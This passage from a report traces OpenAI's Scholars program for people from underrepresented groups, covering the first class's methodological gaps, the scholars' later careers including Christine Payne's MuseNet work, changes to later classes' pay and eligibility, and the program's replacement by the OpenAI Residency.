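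The lack of a test set was more serious. A test set is data that a developer keeps out of training to check at the end how well the model handles examples it has never seen. Rhodes was afraid of having too little training data, so she did not set any aside early in the summer. By the time she needed a test set, she had worked with all her data too much to use it as one, and she had no time to collect more. Without a test set, it is hard to know how much a model has memorized its examples, as Payne's first version of Clara had. Payne could detect this partly because she had kept some pieces out of training and made sure that no piece appeared in both groups.

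A standard course might not have prevented the mistake. Rhodes's syllabus for the first week included a textbook chapter on how to divide data, and her August proposal listed a permanent split among the first tasks. She knew what a test set was for, but other work kept delaying the split. A June deadline for every scholar to show a mentor their data and testing plan would probably have helped her more than another lecture.

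Payne, by then an OpenAI Fellow, described a similar gap to Bhutani. She said she had missed out on "a sense of scientific discipline" by not doing a PhD, and was only then learning to design more rigorous experiments. Three months of largely independent study had evidently been enough to build something impressive, but not to fill that gap.

Rhodes also complained that OpenAI could have done more to prepare scholars for the job market. She wanted to hear from working researchers and engineers about how to find a job and succeed in it. OpenAI could have met much of this request with a few talks by its own staff, without reducing the scholars' freedom to choose what they studied.

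## What became of the first class and how the terms changed

Shortly after the program ended, OpenAI reported that all eight scholars were "going on to work or teach within machine learning". In its October call for the second class, OpenAI wrote more loosely that they had moved on to "work, teach, or otherwise be involved within deep learning". Neither post gives their employers or job titles. Other sources show what four of them did next.

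### Payne and MuseNet

Christine Payne, who later went by Christine McLeavey, has the best-documented career of the eight scholars. She moved from Scholars to OpenAI Fellows, a six-month apprenticeship. She was probably in the fall 2018 Fellows class, whose members' expertise included classical music. Schiavo and colleagues reported in May 2019 that OpenAI had hired all six members of that class as full-time technical staff.

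During the two programs Payne developed MuseNet, a network that can compose four-minute pieces for ten instruments. In a talk transcribed by Girl Geek X (2022), she explained that MuseNet learned from MIDI files, which record what notes to play, when, how loudly and on which instrument, but not the sound itself. Payne turned each file into a sequence of symbols like those in the later version of Clara, her Scholars project, and the network learned to predict the next symbol.

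Each sequence began with the name of a composer or band, so a user could ask for a style by changing the name. Payne gave MuseNet the first six notes of a Chopin nocturne and had it continue the piece in someone else's style. She also found that the network had learned similar internal representations for several French composers, a grouping that she, as a musician, recognized.

After joining OpenAI full-time, she worked on Jukebox, which generates music as raw audio, including singing. A minute of music might take 3,000 symbols in MuseNet's format but about a million numbers as raw audio, so the Jukebox team compressed the recordings, trained a network to generate music in that compressed form, and used other networks to restore the detail.

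By September 2022 Payne was managing OpenAI's Multimodal team, about ten people working on images, audio and video. She had also mentored Alethea Power, a software engineer, in early 2020. Power joined OpenAI after the program and studied "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learns the underlying rule.

### The other seven

Rhodes had hoped the summer would lead to a residency, but she went straight into an engineering job. According to Rhodes's *cv*, she left Microsoft in September 2018 and joined ASAPP, which makes customer service software, as a lead machine learning engineer in January 2019. She stayed for five and a half years. Toward the end, she led three engineers in launching the company's first AI agent for customer support.

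Hannah Davis is almost certainly the Hannah Davis who cofounded the Patient-Led Research Collaborative, a group of long Covid patients who study the illness. The biographies match closely, including the generative music and the interest in datasets. She told the cardiologist Eric Topol that she worked in machine learning before she got sick, and Patient-Led Research Collaborative's *Leadership* gives 25 March 2020 as the date of her first infection. That April, the group carried out the first research on long Covid, according to University of Minnesota's *Hannah Davis, MPS*.

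Holly Grimm signed her workshop paper on CycleGAN as an "Independent Software Developer and Artist", so she had probably not taken a job at an AI laboratory by late 2018.

Much less is known about the remaining four. In July 2018 OpenAI wrote that Dolapo Martins was due to start at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, aiming for a master's in computer science and a PhD in linguistics, and that Munashe Shumba was on leave from his own AI company. Those plans may have changed. The only information about Ifu Aniemeka and Sophia Arakelyan is OpenAI's general statement about the class.

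### What the careers show

Payne's career is good evidence that OpenAI would hire a researcher with neither a doctorate in machine learning nor a previous job in it. In OpenAI's later post announcing its Residency, she called the Scholars program "my foot in the door to get into AI research." But she had also been co-valedictorian of her class at Princeton, had studied the subject on her own for a year before applying, and spent another six months as a Fellow before OpenAI hired her, so it is hard to say how much the three months of Scholars added.

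The Scholars and Fellows programs together worked well for recruiting. In the same post, OpenAI reported that its mentorship programs had led to more than 20 full-time hires over three years, or one in six of its technical staff. It did not give separate figures for the two programs. If that period includes the six Fellows from fall 2018, they account for more than a quarter of the minimum figure.

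These outcomes don't show that the field became more diverse. A laboratory can hire several excellent people from a program without changing who enters machine learning elsewhere, and some of those people might have entered it anyway. Rhodes's job at another company, ASAPP, is closer to what OpenAI said it wanted, but she had already begun moving into machine learning at Microsoft.

### The promised case study

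In July 2018, OpenAI promised to publish a case study of the first class. It repeated the promise when the class finished, explaining that the study would help other organizations start similar programs. It expected to publish the study within months. VentureBeat's *This AI system can adjust the contrast, size, and shape of images*, an article about Grimm's project, also mentioned the planned study.

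A search for the study finds only these promises, and the calls for later classes do not mention it. OpenAI may have shared the study privately, or a public copy may have disappeared, but the simplest explanation is that OpenAI never finished it.

Another company could have copied the stipend, the mentoring and the blog posts from the public announcements. It would have had to guess at the harder parts, such as how reviewers scored 700 applications, how many hours the mentors spent and which kinds of scholars got stuck. OpenAI had this information or could have collected it from the eight scholars and their mentors.

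### Better pay for a longer program

OpenAI ran three more classes. The table shows what OpenAI offered each class and how many scholars it later reported as finishing or listed with a final project.

| Class | Length | Monthly stipend | Total per scholar | Places offered | Scholars with projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | 3 months | $7,500 | $22,500 | 6–10 | 8 |
| Early 2019 | 3 months | $7,500 | $22,500 | 6–10 | 8 |
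| Early 2020 | 4 months | $8,500 | $34,000 | 8 | 7 |
| October 2020 | 6 months | $10,000 | $60,000 | 10 | 9 |

The four classes had at least 32 scholars in total. If all ten places in the last class had been filled, its stipends would have cost $600,000, more than three times the $180,000 for the 2018 class.

For 2019, OpenAI kept the money and the length the same but guaranteed each scholar an interview for a full-time job. It also left applications open for 50 days, twice as long as in 2018, but applications fell from more than 700 to 550, as OpenAI reported in March 2019. The program was still remote, but scholars now had to be in the United States, and OpenAI preferred people who could be "physically present", presumably at its office. That preference fit poorly with the original concern for people who couldn't move to San Francisco, and OpenAI left it out of the next call for applications.

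OpenAI no longer listed the guaranteed interview in its call for early 2020, and the $25,000 of cloud credits came from Microsoft instead of AWS, which had provided them in 2019. OpenAI thanked both companies for the credits, which suggests that both donated them.

The largest changes came with the class that started in October 2020. In a job-board copy of the call for applications, OpenAI (2020) offered recruiting support, guidance on getting into the field and money to take part in a conference. Scholars would also follow a set curriculum, whereas each member of the first class had written their own syllabus.

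OpenAI did not explain these changes or connect them with the first class. They may have been a response to 2018, since Rhodes had reported that nearly everyone planned too much and had asked for more help with the job market. The set curriculum may also have had other causes. OpenAI had already written one for its Fellows and published part of it, and a class that began online during the pandemic may have needed more structure.

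Scholars had begun as a shorter alternative to Fellows and the residencies, but by October 2020 it lasted as long as Fellows. Although the stipend was higher, someone with a job had to leave it for half a year.

### Narrower criteria

For 2019, OpenAI replaced the criterion "impact on you", which concerned the difference the program would make to an applicant, with "community building capabilities", the ability to inspire others to learn deep learning. In 2018, that ability had been part of the criterion on self-motivation and communication.

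For early 2020, OpenAI changed its term for community building to "leadership abilities" and required at least two years of software engineering experience. It also wanted people who had already directed their own work on "large and challenging projects". OpenAI may have concluded from the first class that independent study suited experienced engineers best, though no source reports this.

If it did draw that lesson, Payne was an awkward exception. OpenAI's profile of her mentions no job in software engineering, so the two-year rule, applied strictly, might well have excluded her, even though OpenAI later used her success to advertise the Residency. Martins, who had just graduated, would probably have been ineligible too.

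In its October 2020 call, OpenAI raised its expectations further, encouraging applications from people with a strong mathematical background, experience running an independent project, and a demonstrated interest in machine learning. Applicants should also have finished a practical deep learning course, or be able to finish one before the first day. OpenAI still said machine learning experience was unnecessary, which was true only if a course didn't count as experience. These expectations probably made for a better-prepared class, but they also made the program even less accessible to the people who most needed help getting started.

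### From Scholars to the Residency

In May 2021 OpenAI (2021) announced that nine scholars had completed the six-month program. Their subjects included AI safety, scaling laws (how a model's performance changes with its size, data and computing power) and summarization trained on human feedback. They were the last class, though OpenAI did not describe them that way. When it announced the OpenAI Residency, whose first group would start in April 2022, OpenAI called it an "iteration" of its "former" Scholars and Fellows programs.

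OpenAI dropped the eligibility rule for the Residency, inviting applications from everyone and promising "a special effort to hear from underrepresented groups in technology". The purpose also changed, from improving diversity in the field at large to offering researchers and engineers from other fields a path to a full-time job at OpenAI. Residents would be salaried employees working on active projects with OpenAI's teams, with less emphasis on a curriculum.

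The new terms let in some people the old rules had shut out. A self-taught white programmer from a poor family could apply, and OpenAI offered immigration help to candidates abroad. The new terms were less useful to a parent who could not move. OpenAI's *Residency 2026*, posted in December 2025, places the job in San Francisco, partly in the office, and offers help with relocation.

By 2025 the Residency took about 30 people a year, nearly as many as Scholars had trained in total. Lazarus (2025), in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, reported that OpenAI paid residents an annual salary of $210,000, or about $105,000 for the six-month program. OpenAI required no degree or particular work history but set an "extremely high technical bar" in mathematics and programming. Nearly every resident who performed well received a full-time offer. Lazarus gave no figures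 on residents' race or gender, so it is unclear whether the open program reaches the groups that Scholars was reserved for.

The 2026 posting has no eligibility rule based on group membership and does not repeat the promise of a special effort. It also omits a sentence OpenAI had used in another Residency posting, that the program "strives to include a diverse set of skills and backgrounds". It keeps only a general statement, in the company description, that OpenAI must value the perspectives and experiences of "the full spectrum of humanity". Pay had risen slightly, to $18,300 a month plus equity, according to OpenAI's listing on another job board.

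OpenAI's general hiring pages express a similar position. As of July 2026, OpenAI's *Interview guide* said the company aimed to hire talented people "with diverse perspectives and backgrounds" and was "not credential-driven". In September, OpenAI's *Develop safe, beneficial AI systems* listed internships, residencies and full-time jobs as ways for people early in their careers to join. It called for respect for humanity's full range of experiences but did not mention "diversity, equity, and inclusion". OpenAI's undated statement *What we believe* had used that phrase to describe a company-wide investment.

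The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is closer to the Scholars format. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor, and may work remotely. OpenAI expects them to produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or a dataset, by the end of the fellowship. It welcomes applicants from computer science, social science and other fields, and prioritizes "research ability, technical judgment, and execution over specific credentials".
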